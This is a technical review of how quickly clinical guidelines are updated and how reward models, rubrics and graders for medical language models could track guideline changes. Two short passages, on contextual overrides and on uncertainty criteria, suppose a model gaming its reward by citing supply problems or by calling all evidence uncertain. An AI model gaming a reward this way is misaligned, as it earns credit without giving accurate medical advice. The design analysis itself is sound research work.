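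The study used survival analysis to estimate how long recommendations lasted. Each time one or more recommendations ended, this method calculates what fraction of those still in force survived. The study censored recommendations that were still in force on 31 August 2022, counting them as survivors up to that date and then dropping them from the calculation, so nobody had to guess when they would end.

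| Recommendations | Number | Median survival in days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,182 | 739 |
| How to organise services | 620 | 739 |
| Treatments other than drugs | 80 | 775 |
| Drug treatments | 205 | 335 |
| Treatments of any kind, based on quantitative evidence | 58 | 205 |

The overall median of about two years mostly reflects recommendations that weren't based on trials. Most of the 1,182 recommendations were about running services during a pandemic, and 1,074 rested on the committee's consensus, with no studies cited. The 58 treatment recommendations based on quantitative evidence are closest to what a medical reward would use. Half of them lasted less than seven months, though that estimate is uncertain because there are so few.

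A recommendation's life could also end without a change in the advice. The researchers counted rewording for clarity as a minor update, and their major updates included withdrawals, mergers with other guidelines, and new evidence reviews that left the wording unchanged. In nearly every category, the longest-lasting quarter of recommendations survived beyond 775, 781 or 795 days. These similar figures suggest that NICE retired many recommendations in batches around the same dates, rather than one by one as new evidence overtook them.

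How long a recommendation survives also doesn't show how far it lags behind the evidence, because it may stand for two years either because no new trial appeared or because nobody looked. The study's closest measure of lag is the time from the trigger for an update, such as a relevant trial or a drug safety warning, to the publication of the new version. This averaged 29 days, and 38 days for recommendations based on quantitative evidence.

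Those figures cover only preparation and publication. McFarlane and colleagues did not measure how long a trial had been public before it became a trigger, although weekly searches should have kept that wait short for a trial that was decisive on its own. They attributed the speed partly to a panel of experts whom NICE could convene when needed and partly to reusing data that other organisations had already extracted. The Australian Taskforce, which worked on a weekly cycle, was even faster at its peak.

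For comparison, McFarlane and colleagues cite an earlier survival analysis in which NICE's ordinary clinical guidelines had a median lifespan of 60 months. The two figures measure slightly different things, because one is for whole guidelines and the other is for single recommendations. A five-year-old guideline may contain some advice that has been wrong for four years and some that is still sound. A developer who copied it into a rubric could not easily tell which advice was still sound.

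### Cancer guidelines in Germany

Cancer is a better test of normal times than COVID-19, which brought an unusual number of trials and emergency funding, because new cancer drugs arrive steadily and panels mostly update their guidelines at intervals. Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues (2025), in *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates*, matched the treatments named in German cancer guidelines with trial registers and published trial reports. They looked for treatments that a guideline first recommended between 2022 and 2024, when the German programme updated 12 of its 34 guidelines. Software proposed candidates and people checked each one, which left 22 treatments.

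When a treatment had a phase III trial, the large kind that usually determines whether doctors adopt a drug, the panel recommended it an average of 1.7 years after the trial was published. When the panel relied on smaller phase I or II trials, the recommendation took three years. The average time from the first test in humans to a recommendation was about nine years. For one trial, the recommendation took almost 12 years, while the panel recommended a few treatments before their trial results were published.

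These averages probably understate the delay because they include only treatments that reached a guideline. A drug whose trial came out in 2021 and that still had no recommendation in 2024 is left out, whereas a survival analysis would have included it as a censored case. The averages also come from only 22 treatments in one country's cancer programme, which is a small basis for a general figure.

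The guideline on oesophageal cancer suggests that most of the lag is a wait for the next scheduled search. Its search covered publications from January 2019 to April 2022. Two phase III trials of the drug ipilimumab came out just before the search and went into the update, while reports of two more came out shortly after it and missed that round. A trial published at a random point in those 39 months would have waited, on average, more than a year and a half just for the search. That is about as long as the average lag for phase III trials across all 22 treatments, though the comparison is rough because successive searches can overlap.

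The search returned 3,147 records, of which 267 were worth reading in full. It missed six relevant trial reports because its search terms did not include the drugs' names.

### Which wait is the longest

| Case | Waiting for a search and a decision | Preparation | Publication | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO on corticosteroids, 2020 | none, as work began on the day of the preprint | most of the 72 days | the rest of the 72 days | preparation, while WHO gathered more trials |
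| Cochrane's COVID-19 reviews | about 100 days for the search, where the team repeated it | under 3 months for 17 of 32 versions | usually under 3 months until October 2021, then 3 to 12 months | the next search, if it never came; otherwise publication, after October 2021 |
| NICE's COVID-19 guidelines | weekly search; wait for a decision unmeasured | 29 days, together with publication | included in the 29 days | unknown |
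| German cancer guidelines | over 18 months for the search in the oesophageal example | unmeasured | unmeasured | the next search |

The remedy depends on the cause of the delay. More staff to extract data would have helped WHO only a little in the summer of 2020, because it was mainly waiting for other investigators to share their results. Extra staff would also do almost nothing for a German guideline whose next search is two years away. Quick, frequent checks for important trials would save that guideline far more time, even if each update still took as long to prepare.

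The American Society of Clinical Oncology's guideline panels rely on targeted searches and their own expertise. According to Borchert and colleagues, the society has issued a rapid update on lung cancer after a single phase III trial.

### Can AI shorten the lag?

Most software for living evidence is meant to speed up preparation. *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research up to April 2025 and found 24 studies that used a total of 34 tools. Eighteen of the tools helped with searching and screening, 20 with extracting data or assessing bias, and 10 with analysis. Many did more than one job. Only one, RobotReviewer LIVE, helped publish an update, the stage where many of Cochrane's reviews got stuck.

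Only three of the studies measured efficiency. In one, a tool cut the screening time per abstract by 46%. In another, a tool saved between two and 13 hours. The tools rarely missed relevant studies, with an average recall of 96% across nine studies. Their precision, the share of selected records that were relevant, ranged from 0.2% to 100%. Song and colleagues conclude that AI makes living reviews more efficient. That is a fair conclusion about screening, but saving a few hours would barely shorten an eight-month lag.

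#### Noticing new trials

Software that monitors the literature could remove the long wait for the next scheduled search. Borchert and colleagues tested filters meant to pick out only trials likely to change a guideline. For Hodgkin lymphoma, the strictest filter returned ten trial reports, all of them relevant, but missed 30 others that the guideline team needed. For oesophageal cancer, a looser filter found 20 of the 35 relevant reports along with 35 irrelevant ones. Such filters can't replace a full search, but they could prompt a panel to run one early.

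In March 2026, OpenEvidence and AAO-HNSF announced a pilot along these lines in a press release. OpenEvidence runs an AI search service for doctors, and AAO-HNSF is the foundation of the American academy of ear, nose and throat surgeons. Their system compares each recommendation with the current literature and flags those that new evidence supports revising and those it reaffirms. The foundation has applied it to several of its guidelines. The press release has no figures on how soon the system detects a trial, how many of its flags are correct or whether any recommendation has changed as a result.

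In September 2025, AAO-HNSF (2025) described its usual practice as updating guidelines every five to ten years, which leaves plenty of room to shorten the delay. But the same notice mentioned five approved updates that were still waiting their turn. If the foundation's panels are the bottleneck, flagging outdated guidelines sooner will mostly lengthen the queue, though it may help the foundation put the most urgent updates first.

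#### Preparing the update

Recent language models can do much of the preparation. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes otto-SR, a workflow that screens articles, extracts data and assesses the risk of bias. In screening, it found 96.7% of the eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers, and was about as good as they were at rejecting ineligible ones. It also extracted data more accurately than the researchers did (93.1% compared with 79.7%).

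The team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analysis of all 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's database. It processed 146,276 records in two days, according to a conference abstract of the same study. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had found 64, though some of the extra studies may have been published after the original searches. Two people checked every discrepancy. With the new data, a result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in a third.

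In *GUIDE*, Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) timed the update of an actual recommendation. In 2017 NICE advised surgeons not to offer people having cataract surgery multifocal lenses, which are meant to give both near and distance vision. Two groups at a Chinese eye hospital reconsidered this advice. One worked without AI. In the other, two cataract specialists used GUIDE, a set of language model agents that search, screen, extract data, rate the evidence and draft recommendations. The specialists stepped in at set points and whenever two agents disagreed.

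| | With GUIDE | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 192 minutes, including 65 of expert time | 23 days |
| Screening | 55 minutes | 54 hours |
| Data extraction | 38 minutes | 76 hours |
| Studies included | 27 | 25 |
| Who weighed the evidence | six AI agents and two specialists | a committee of eight |
| Result | consider multifocal lenses | consider multifocal lenses |

Fifteen outside eye specialists rated their agreement with the recommendations on a five-point scale, without knowing where each came from. NICE's original averaged 1.5, the GUIDE version 3.7 and the people-only version 3.9. The difference between the two new versions was not statistically significant, but 15 raters are too few to show that they are equally good. The 192 minutes of work is also not directly comparable with the 23 calendar days, which include nights and breaks. Even so, the people-only group worked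 about 138 hours on screening, extraction and appraisal before its committee met for three days.

The time saved is small compared with the whole lag. NICE's advice dated from 2017 and had stood for about nine years when Lin and colleagues reopened the question, by which time some two dozen newer studies had accumulated. The 23 days of preparation would have been less than 1% of that period. Both timings also ended at a draft, before any consultation or formal approval. A system like GUIDE could still shorten the lag a great deal if updates took so little work that panels reopened their questions every few months, but nobody has yet tested whether they would.

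The specialists spent little time on GUIDE, but their changes were important to the result. They added costs to the list of outcomes, which the system had left out, and narrowed a search that had returned 9,740 records. In a separate test on 12 questions from NICE's eye guidelines, the researchers removed both the human experts and the cross-checks between agents. Agreement with NICE's certainty ratings fell from 86% to 69%, and the share of draft recommendations that matched NICE's exactly fell from 83% to 50%. One agent judged that a trial had properly concealed which treatment the next patient would get because its report contained the word "sealed". That agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models, so the gap may be smaller now.

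Cross-checking can also miss data, because GUIDE alerts the experts when its agents disagree, and a number that both agents overlook raises no alert. On 20 questions from other specialties, such as cardiology, GUIDE left out 19% of the data it should have extracted, even with an expert taking part. A reward built on such a guideline could reflect those omissions. Because the panel includes AI agents, one language model might also be helping to write the standard used to score another.

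#### Putting the stages together

There is still little evidence that automation works in a real guideline programme. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies published up to the end of 2025 and found none that had tested a complete automated process in a working programme. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Automation Into Living Guideline Development* (Ismaila, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) searched more narrowly for frameworks or methods that apply AI or automation to living guidelines. It found only three published by March 2026, one of them from 2009, and none covered drafting or publishing recommendations.

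Some of the remaining delay is deliberate. In November 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that set standards for reviews published *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). It makes the people who produce a review ultimately responsible for it, including for the decision to use AI. It also calls for human oversight and asks authors to report any AI that makes or suggests judgements.

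Ella Flemyng, who heads editorial policy at Cochrane, told The New Republic in *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* that there was not yet enough evidence for a blanket roll-out of any of these tools, and that a team should validate a tool in its own review before relying on it. She spoke in January 2026, before the GUIDE results, but those covered one cataract recommendation and would hardly have settled the matter. The delay from validation matters more the more often a team updates. A week makes little difference to a guideline that its panel reopens every five years, but it would have doubled the Australian Taskforce's weekly cycle if the team had needed to repeat the validation each time.

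## How can a medical reward be tied to a guideline?

Updating a guideline faster helps a language model only if the model's reward is based on that guideline. The best-known health rubrics are based on physicians' criteria instead. OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how well language models handle health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries. The benchmark covers 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote separate criteria for each one. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and an answer's score is the points it earns compared with the maximum possible, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

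### Rubrics that rest on physicians' judgement

Other teams have since used rubrics of this kind for training. For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,034 medical questions from real users, each with two answers from language models. Three physicians chose the better answer in each pair. GPT-5.1 then drafted criteria from the question, the two answers and the majority's choice, and two physicians had to approve every rubric. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, with these rubrics raised its score on the hardest part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%.

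The drafting prompt contained no guideline, so the standard was whatever the physicians believed at the time. All three chose the same answer in only 55.2% of the pairs, though a preference between two answers can depend on style as much as on medicine.

*Health-SCORE* condenses HealthBench's criteria for tasks involving health data into 29 general ones. A language model picks the criteria that suit each new question, and a grader applies them. One principle behind them is that an answer should stay faithful to the patient's recorded results. Because criteria like this contain no treatment advice, they hardly go out of date, but a model also can't learn from them that the advice has changed. Whether the reward favours the right drug then depends on the medical knowledge the grader already has.

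### A proposal to anchor rewards in guidelines

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argued that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion could turn regional habits and individual physicians' quirks into a standard, and that automated graders might add their own biases. They were particularly concerned about Africa and other poorer settings, where limited coverage of neglected tropical diseases and mismatches with local guidelines make these problems worse.

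*Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) describes the same 48,562 criteria as aligned with authoritative guidelines. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a physician can write a criterion that agrees with a guideline without recording which recommendation it reflects. If that recommendation later changes, a developer without such a record can find the affected criteria only by searching through the rubrics.

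Mutisya and colleagues propose computing rewards from version-controlled clinical guidelines that incorporate systematic reviews and GRADE ratings. Their proposal is a roadmap rather than an experiment, so the examples below only illustrate how its parts might work.

**Rubric-to-guideline links** would connect each rubric criterion to the recommendation it is based on. For example, a criterion about compression stockings after a stroke could carry the identifier and version of the matching recommendation in the stroke guideline. If the publisher kept a usable record of versions, the developer could list every criterion that depended on a recommendation when the panel revised it.

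**Evidence-weighted scoring** would give a criterion more weight when the evidence behind it is stronger. This has side effects that are not obvious, so the section ends with a worked example that shows them.

**Contextual override logic** would let a patient's circumstances take precedence over the general recommendation. If a clinic can't obtain the first-choice drug, an answer that recommends the second choice shouldn't lose marks. An override could also switch the reward to a national guideline that differs from WHO's. The conditions would have to be strict, since a policy model might otherwise learn to get credit for any drug by mentioning supply problems.

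The roadmap also includes delayed feedback from patient outcomes. In principle, this feedback could show that patients did badly when a model followed the guideline, but it would arrive slowly, and many other things affect outcomes.

Tying rewards to guidelines would remove less opinion than the proposal implies. Most of NICE's COVID-19 recommendations, for example, rested on the committee's consensus alone. That is probably still a better standard than one physician's view, because committee members have to persuade each other, and the wording and date of their recommendations are public. But many HealthBench criteria would have no guideline to link to, because the benchmark's themes include asking for missing information and adapting answers to the user's expertise, which clinical guidelines rarely cover.

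### Five places to keep the standard

Researchers have built medical rewards and graders that store their reference standard in one of five places. The location determines what a developer has to edit when a recommendation changes.

| Where the standard is | What the developer edits | Does the reward model need retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's weights | training labels that reflect the old advice | yes |
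| Reference answers | each affected answer and any reasoning stored with it | no |
| Rubrics generated from the guideline | the source documents, then the rubrics | no |
| Text retrieved during grading | the document collection | no, if the model follows the new text |
| Evidence supplied with the question | the document collection, plus any reference answers that remain in the reward | no |

In all five designs, the policy model's old behavior persists until the developer retrains it, unless something corrects it when it answers, such as a copy of the new guideline.

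#### The reward model's weights

In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model, which labels each step of medical reasoning as right or wrong. The model has 8 billion parameters. The team took questions from seven existing collections and made a flawed copy of each correct chain of reasoning, for example by deleting a safety check or altering a number. After 86 physicians reviewed the material, the team trained the model on 13,740 chains.

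Each model's score is the average of two F1 values, one for errors and one for correct steps. For errors, F1 combines the share of errors a model catches with the share of the steps it flags that are actually wrong. The trained model scored 86.6%, compared with 75.4% for the best of 20 models that received only instructions. The trained model still missed nearly half of the errors in which a chain skipped a necessary earlier step, and about a third of the missing safety checks.

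Those results support training a specialised judge, but such a judge is hard to update. Nobody can inspect the model to see which treatments it will mark as correct. If a panel reverses its advice on a drug, chains of reasoning that recommend the drug become flawed, and the developer has to find them, relabel their steps and retrain the model. Skipping the physicians' review would make this quicker, but in Zheng and colleagues' comparison that review raised the share of errors caught by 6.55 percentage points and cut false alarms on correct chains from 5.6% to 2.1%.

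#### Reference answers: the radiology experiment

Reference answers are easier to correct because a developer can read them. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (Tziakouri and Menolascina, 2025) tested this design with an actual guideline, the American College of Radiology's Appropriateness Criteria. The criteria rate imaging procedures for particular clinical situations as usually appropriate, possibly appropriate or usually not appropriate. Expert panels review the literature, rate the evidence with GRADE and write a justification for their ratings. By September 2025 the criteria covered 257 topics.

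Tziakouri and Menolascina used 30 of these topics, yielding about 1,800 entries. Each entry paired a condition, a variant of it and an imaging procedure with the panel's rating and justification. They left out entries on which the panel had not reached consensus and set aside 30% of the rest for testing. Under human supervision, a language model condensed the justifications into short factual claims.

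They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the rating and explain it. The training algorithm was GRPO. Their main reward multiplied a check on the rating by a measure of the reasoning:

$$R_{\text{joint}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{rating correct}] \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos\left(e_i^{\text{gold}}, e_j^{\text{gen}}\right)$$

The first factor is 1 if the model's rating matches the panel's and 0 otherwise. The rest compares the panel's $N$ claims with the sentences the model wrote. Software turns each sentence into a list of numbers, $e$, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and the cosine measures how similar two lists are. The formula takes the highest cosine for each of the panel's claims and averages them. If three claims have best matches of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the reward is 0.7 when the rating is right and 0 when it is wrong.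 A separate reward of 1 or 0 covered the format.

The researchers compared this with simpler versions. Some versions also received condensed abstracts of the studies that the panel had cited:

| Version | Abstracts supplied | Reward for reasoning | Macro F1 | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no | none | 33.5% | 1.0 |
| Citations | yes | none | 45.6% | 1.2 |
| LLM Eval | yes | score from a second language model | 52.7% | 1.8 |
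| MedReason-Embed | yes | joint reward | 51.6% | 1.3 |

Macro F1 weights the three ratings equally. This matters because about 64% of the entries were "usually not appropriate", so a model could look accurate by giving that answer nearly every time.

The version trained with the joint reward beat the baseline by 18 percentage points, but about 12 of those points came from the abstracts and only about six from the reward for reasoning. The joint-reward version did about as well as the one that used a second language model as a judge, and it took less time to train.

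The small model also beat Llama-3.1-405B, an untrained model about 50 times its size, which scored 47.0%. But the larger model did better on four conditions outside the training topics, scoring 51.7% to the small model's 44.5%. Four conditions are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that some of what the small model learned was specific to its 30 training topics.

The criteria in this experiment were fixed at one point in time, and Tziakouri and Menolascina did not change a rating and retrain the model. They suggest their system could help panels refine guidelines as research emerges, but this is also untested.

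In their design, the abstracts and the ratings enter the system separately, so a developer might update only the abstracts. If a new trial had overturned a rating, a model that followed the trial would then receive no reward. If the developer corrected only the rating, the model would be rewarded for the new answer, but its explanation would still be compared with the panel's old claims.

#### Rubrics generated from the guideline

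Software can also write the rubric from the guideline, and can then write new criteria for each new edition. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) built such a system for lung cancer. They designed it to test models, not to train them, but its criteria have the form a reward would need.

The system starts with the non-small cell lung cancer guideline from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres. It collects the papers the guideline cites, the papers those cite, and one further layer of citations. The researchers then freeze the collection, and the system uses it to write questions that range from simple facts to cases in which the evidence is thin or conflicting.

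To write each rubric, an AI agent frames the question as a human reviewer would, then looks for an answer first in guidelines, then in systematic reviews, randomised trials and observational studies. If it finds too little, it widens the question, for example by accepting a broader group of patients. It also records conflicts and how certain the evidence is.

The agent extracts positive and negative criteria from its draft answer. Positive criteria are graded from essential to merely useful, and negative criteria by how much harm the mistake could do. An answer that contains dangerous advice fails, regardless of the credit it earns on other criteria. The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, and the system records the source for its criteria. These citations are close to the rubric-to-guideline links that Mutisya and colleagues want.

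*Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems* (2026) also generates rubrics from medical knowledge. Using the rubrics to guide revisions improved answer quality by 9.2%, which suggests that generated criteria can help improve answers as well as score them.

Freezing the sources makes GAPS reproducible, but it leaves the rubrics at least as far behind the evidence as the guideline is. The collection follows citations backwards only, so it can't include a trial published a week after the guideline. When a new edition of the guideline appears, the developer has to rebuild the collection and regenerate the rubrics. A language model may produce different criteria or wording on a second run, even where the advice is the same, which would make scores before and after the update hard to compare. Regenerating only the criteria that cite a changed passage would limit this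 problem.

A reversal needs extra care because it can affect both lists of criteria. Suppose a panel starts recommending a drug it previously considered dangerous. If the developer adds the drug to the essential criteria but forgets to remove it from the dangerous ones, the same recommendation will both earn credit and make the answer fail.

#### Text retrieved during grading

A reward model can also read the guideline while it grades. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, trained a process reward model whose input includes documents retrieved from guidelines, textbooks and other medical literature, alongside the question and the reasoning. To create the training labels, a larger language model read the documents and the correct answer and marked each step as right or wrong. The finished model gives every step a score from 0 to 1, and a chain of reasoning gets the score of its weakest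 step:

$$RM(D, q, S) = \min_i r_{s_i}$$

Here $D$ is the set of documents, $q$ the question, $S$ the chain of reasoning and $r_{s_i}$ the score of step $i$.

In one example about a pregnancy with too much amniotic fluid, the fifth reasoning step includes the claim that a blockage in the fetus's urethra can cause the excess. One of the retrieved documents states that this blockage leads to too little fluid, and Med-PRM's scores drop sharply from that step onwards. A conventional process reward model, which works without retrieved documents, gives the same steps fairly high scores.

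If a developer replaced that document, the scores could change the same day, without any retraining. Of the five designs, this one offers the shortest route from a revised guideline to a revised reward. Several things could still get in the way:

- The reward model has medical knowledge in its weights as well. A version without documents already beat older methods of training such models, and retrieval improved it further. Yun and colleagues did not test what happens when a document contradicts what the model learned in training.
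- The search for documents uses the reasoning as well as the question. Reasoning that favours an outdated drug could therefore bring up an outdated guideline on that drug, if the old version is still in the collection.
- Documents had to fit into 3,072 tokens, or somewhat over 2,000 words, so the system could cut off the passage that had changed.

Yun and colleagues used their reward model, Med-PRM, to choose among as many as 64 answers to a question and to select good answers for further training. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 68.8%. Taking the most common of its 64 answers raised this to 74.9%, and adding Med-PRM's scores to the vote raised it to 78.2%. The reward model contributed about three of the nine points gained.

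Choosing among answers lets a new document affect which one the user sees before anyone retrains the policy model, as long as at least one of the 64 answers contains the new advice.

Formal constraints, like retrieval, can hold a model to a guideline. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) compares one such method, VerClin, with retrieval. On HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, VerClin gained most in care consultations, documentation and cases designed to be difficult, while retrieval did better on medical research and on questions asked in good faith. These results concern the quality of answers, and nobody seems to have compared the two as sources of reward.

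#### Evidence supplied with the question

The last design rewards a model for using whatever evidence it receives. In theory, the reward never needs updating, because it scores agreement with the supplied text, which a developer can replace.

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, trained models to diagnose heart conditions from intensive care records. The models listed five possible diagnoses and gave their reasons. A second model, trained to recognise whether one text supports or contradicts another, compared the reasons with the patient's record and with any medical documents retrieved for the case. Its grounding score, $\Delta$, is the probability that the text supports the reasons minus the probability that it contradicts them, so it runs from −1 to 1. The full reward is:

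$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{correct}} + 2 \cdot \frac{\Delta + 1}{2}$$

With this reward, Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, improved its F1 score for the top three diagnoses from 37.0 to 54.5. The share of its diagnoses that were both correct and well supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%.

The formula still includes $r_{\text{correct}}$, which compares the diagnoses with reference answers. For diagnosis this causes little trouble, since a new trial doesn't change what was wrong with a past patient. Treatment advice is different. Suppose a developer used the same reward for treatment questions and supplied a revised guideline but left the old reference answers in place. An answer that follows the new guideline would lose the point for correctness, and one that follows the old advice would keep it. If both have the right format, the new advice earns more only when:

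$$\Delta_{\text{new}} - \Delta_{\text{old}} > 1$$

If the grounding scores are, for example, 0.9 for the new advice and −0.9 for the old, the difference is 1.8, which is enough for the reward to favour the new advice. If the scores are 0.4 and −0.3, the difference is only 0.7 and the reward still favours the outdated answer. To prevent this, a developer would have to update or drop the reference answers.

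Leaving an old guideline in the collection can also lead the system to reward outdated answers. The system compares the model's reasons with each document separately and keeps only the strongest result, whether support or contradiction. An outdated answer may match the old guideline more strongly than it contradicts the new one, and it would then earn nearly full marks for grounding.

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewards the handling of evidence in more detail. Its 15 criteria cover five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision. A grader scores each step of the model's reasoning on the stages relevant to it. With this reward, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 61.2% accuracy on seven medical benchmarks, compared with 56.5% with a reward for correct answers alone.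 The same criteria apply to every question, so they would not need to change when a guideline does. But the reward also depends on matching fixed exam answers, and the researchers acknowledge that they used a fixed pool of documents and have not yet tested changing evidence.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how an answer can be faithful to evidence that is out of date by WHO's standard. The question concerns a 12-year-old with four skin patches caused by leprosy. They present one answer as a model of good reasoning. It classifies the disease as the milder form and follows a retrieved passage recommending two drugs. The contrasting answer misclassifies the disease and chooses three drugs. But since 2018, WHO's leprosy guidelines have recommended all three drugs for both forms, with a shorter course for the milder one.

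### Weighting criteria by the certainty of the evidence

Evidence-weighted scoring could work with any reward that uses separate criteria. One simple version multiplies each criterion's usual weight, $w_j$, by a factor $g_j$ that depends on its GRADE rating:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j g_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j g_j}$$

As before, $c_j$ records whether the answer meets the criterion. For illustration, let $g_j$ be 1.0 for high certainty, 0.75 for moderate, 0.5 for low and 0.25 for very low.

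Suppose that in 2022 a woman asks about baricitinib and ivermectin for her father, who is in hospital with severe COVID-19. High-certainty evidence showed that baricitinib reduces deaths. The evidence on ivermectin and deaths was of very low certainty, and WHO advised using it only in trials. The rubric has two criteria, each with a usual weight of 1.0. One rewards saying that baricitinib lowers the risk of death, and the other rewards advising against ivermectin outside a trial. The adjusted weights are 1.0 for the baricitinib criterion and 0.25 for the ivermectin criterion.

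All three answers below are right about baricitinib, but they differ on ivermectin:

- Answer A recommends it.
- Answer B advises against it outside a trial and claims that research has proved it useless.
- Answer C gives the same advice as B but explains that the evidence is too uncertain to show whether the drug works.

| Scoring method | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual weights | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
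| Weighted by certainty | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weighted by certainty, with an extra criterion for saying that the evidence on ivermectin is very uncertain | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

Weighting by certainty raises answer A's score from 0.50 to 0.80, so the penalty for recommending an unproven drug is much smaller. It also does not separate B from C, although B tells the family something nobody knew in 2022. The weights change only how much each criterion counts, so to reward honesty about the evidence, the rubric needs a criterion about what the answer tells the user. That criterion should have a substantial weight of its own (1.0 in this example).

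The training algorithm can also cancel the effect of the weights. The version of GRPO that Tamo and colleagues use subtracts the average reward for a group of answers to one question from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers in a group resemble A and half resemble C, the rewards are 0.50 and 1.00 with the usual weights, and 0.80 and 1.00 when weighted by certainty. After the division, both sets become −1 and +1, so the model receives the same training signal. The certainty weights make a difference only when answers in a group do well on different criteria, for example when one is right about baricitinib and another about ivermectin.

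Another problem is that many strong recommendations rest on low-certainty evidence, as in the Irish guidelines that Chong and colleagues examined. The factors above would cut the weight of these recommendations by at least half, even those about life-threatening illnesses.

A rubric would do better to weight criteria about what to do by the strength of the recommendation, and to use the certainty rating to decide what the answer should say about the evidence. When a recommendation is conditional, the rubric could accept either choice if the answer explains what the choice depends on.

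Some existing systems already do parts of this. The hardest questions in GAPS require answers that acknowledge gaps in the evidence, and Zheng and colleagues trained their reward model to recognise overconfident claims. Lyu and colleagues have principles for handling uncertainty, but these mostly concern facts about the patient that an online conversation can't establish, such as the result of a physical examination. An answer can admit that such facts are unknown and still overstate what the trials found.

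A criterion that rewards expressing uncertainty also invites reward hacking, because a model could earn the points by calling all evidence uncertain. The rubric for the woman's question would therefore need a second criterion that rewards saying the evidence for baricitinib is strong.

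## How are changes in a guideline recorded so that a reward can follow them?

Somebody has to notice that a recommendation has changed and work out which criteria depend on it before a developer can correct a rubric or a reference answer. A guideline's version number is little help, because a new version may change only one recommendation out of two hundred. The developer needs a separate record for each recommendation, including those no longer in force.

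### What a usable record contains

In September 2022, the WHO panel split its advice on remdesivir for hospital patients into separate recommendations for severe and critical illness, and reversed only the one for severe illness. This makes it a good test of how to record changes. The table shows how a record could capture the change for severe illness, using an invented identifier.

| Field | Version 1 | Version 2 |
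|---|---|---|
| Identifier | remdesivir-1 | remdesivir-1 |
| Population | hospital patients, however ill | patients with severe illness |
| Action | do not give remdesivir | give remdesivir |
| Strength | conditional | conditional |
| Certainty | a GRADE rating for each outcome | the panel's new ratings |
| Source passage | the exact text and its place in the guideline | the new text and its place |
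| In force from | 20 November 2020 | 16 September 2022 |
| Superseded on | 16 September 2022 | blank until the panel replaces it |

A recommendation's identifier has to stay the same when the guideline's layout changes. If it were just the recommendation's number in the document, adding one near the top would break the links to every recommendation below it. The advice for critical illness needs its own identifier, remdesivir-2, and a note that it also descends from version 1. Without that note, a developer would lose track of the criteria about ventilated patients.

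The record also needs the date the training system detected the change, which no guideline can supply. Suppose a developer's software checks for updates once a month and finds the new remdesivir advice on 1 October 2022. On 20 September, and again on 10 October, the grader gives full marks to an answer advising against the drug in severe illness.

Both scores conflict with WHO's advice at the time, but for different reasons. In September the grader correctly applied the latest record it had, so the remedy is to check for updates more often. By October the system had the new record, but somebody had failed to update the criterion. An auditor who knew only when the advice came into force would treat both scores as the same fault. An auditor who knew only when the system received the advice would judge the September score correct and miss the delay.

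Database designers call records with both kinds of date "bitemporal." The developer can control only the part of the update lag between the two dates.

A system may also learn of a change before it takes effect. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network's *Embargo policy* lets some licensees use content before publication so that their software is ready in time. A reward that switched to this content as soon as it was received would apply the change too early.

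### What publishers provide

MAGICapp, the platform that carried the Australian and WHO guidelines on COVID-19, comes closest to the record described above. According to MAGICapp's *Our database model*, it stores recommendations, clinical questions, outcomes and references as separate items, each with a full audit trail. One reference can be linked to any number of recommendations. In principle, a developer could start from a withdrawn trial, such as the Egyptian study of ivermectin, and list every recommendation linked to it.

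In 2019 MAGICapp added a version history for each recommendation (*v8.3 May 9th 2019*, 2019). Authors can comment on what changed and label a recommendation "New" or "Updated". They can also add these labels retrospectively, so developers should save a dated copy of whatever they retrieve. Other software can fetch public guidelines without logging in, but MAGICapp never makes drafts public.

Software that checks only the version number could still use the wrong version or miss a change in status. Administrators can choose which published version counts as current, according to MAGICapp's *v11.10, v11.11 August 2024* (2024), so the highest number is not necessarily the one in force. Since August 2026, they have also been able to change a guideline's status label without publishing a new version, as MAGICapp's *New releases 2026.4 and 2026.5, August 2026* (2026) explains. It is safer to compare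 the status and the text of each recommendation at every check.

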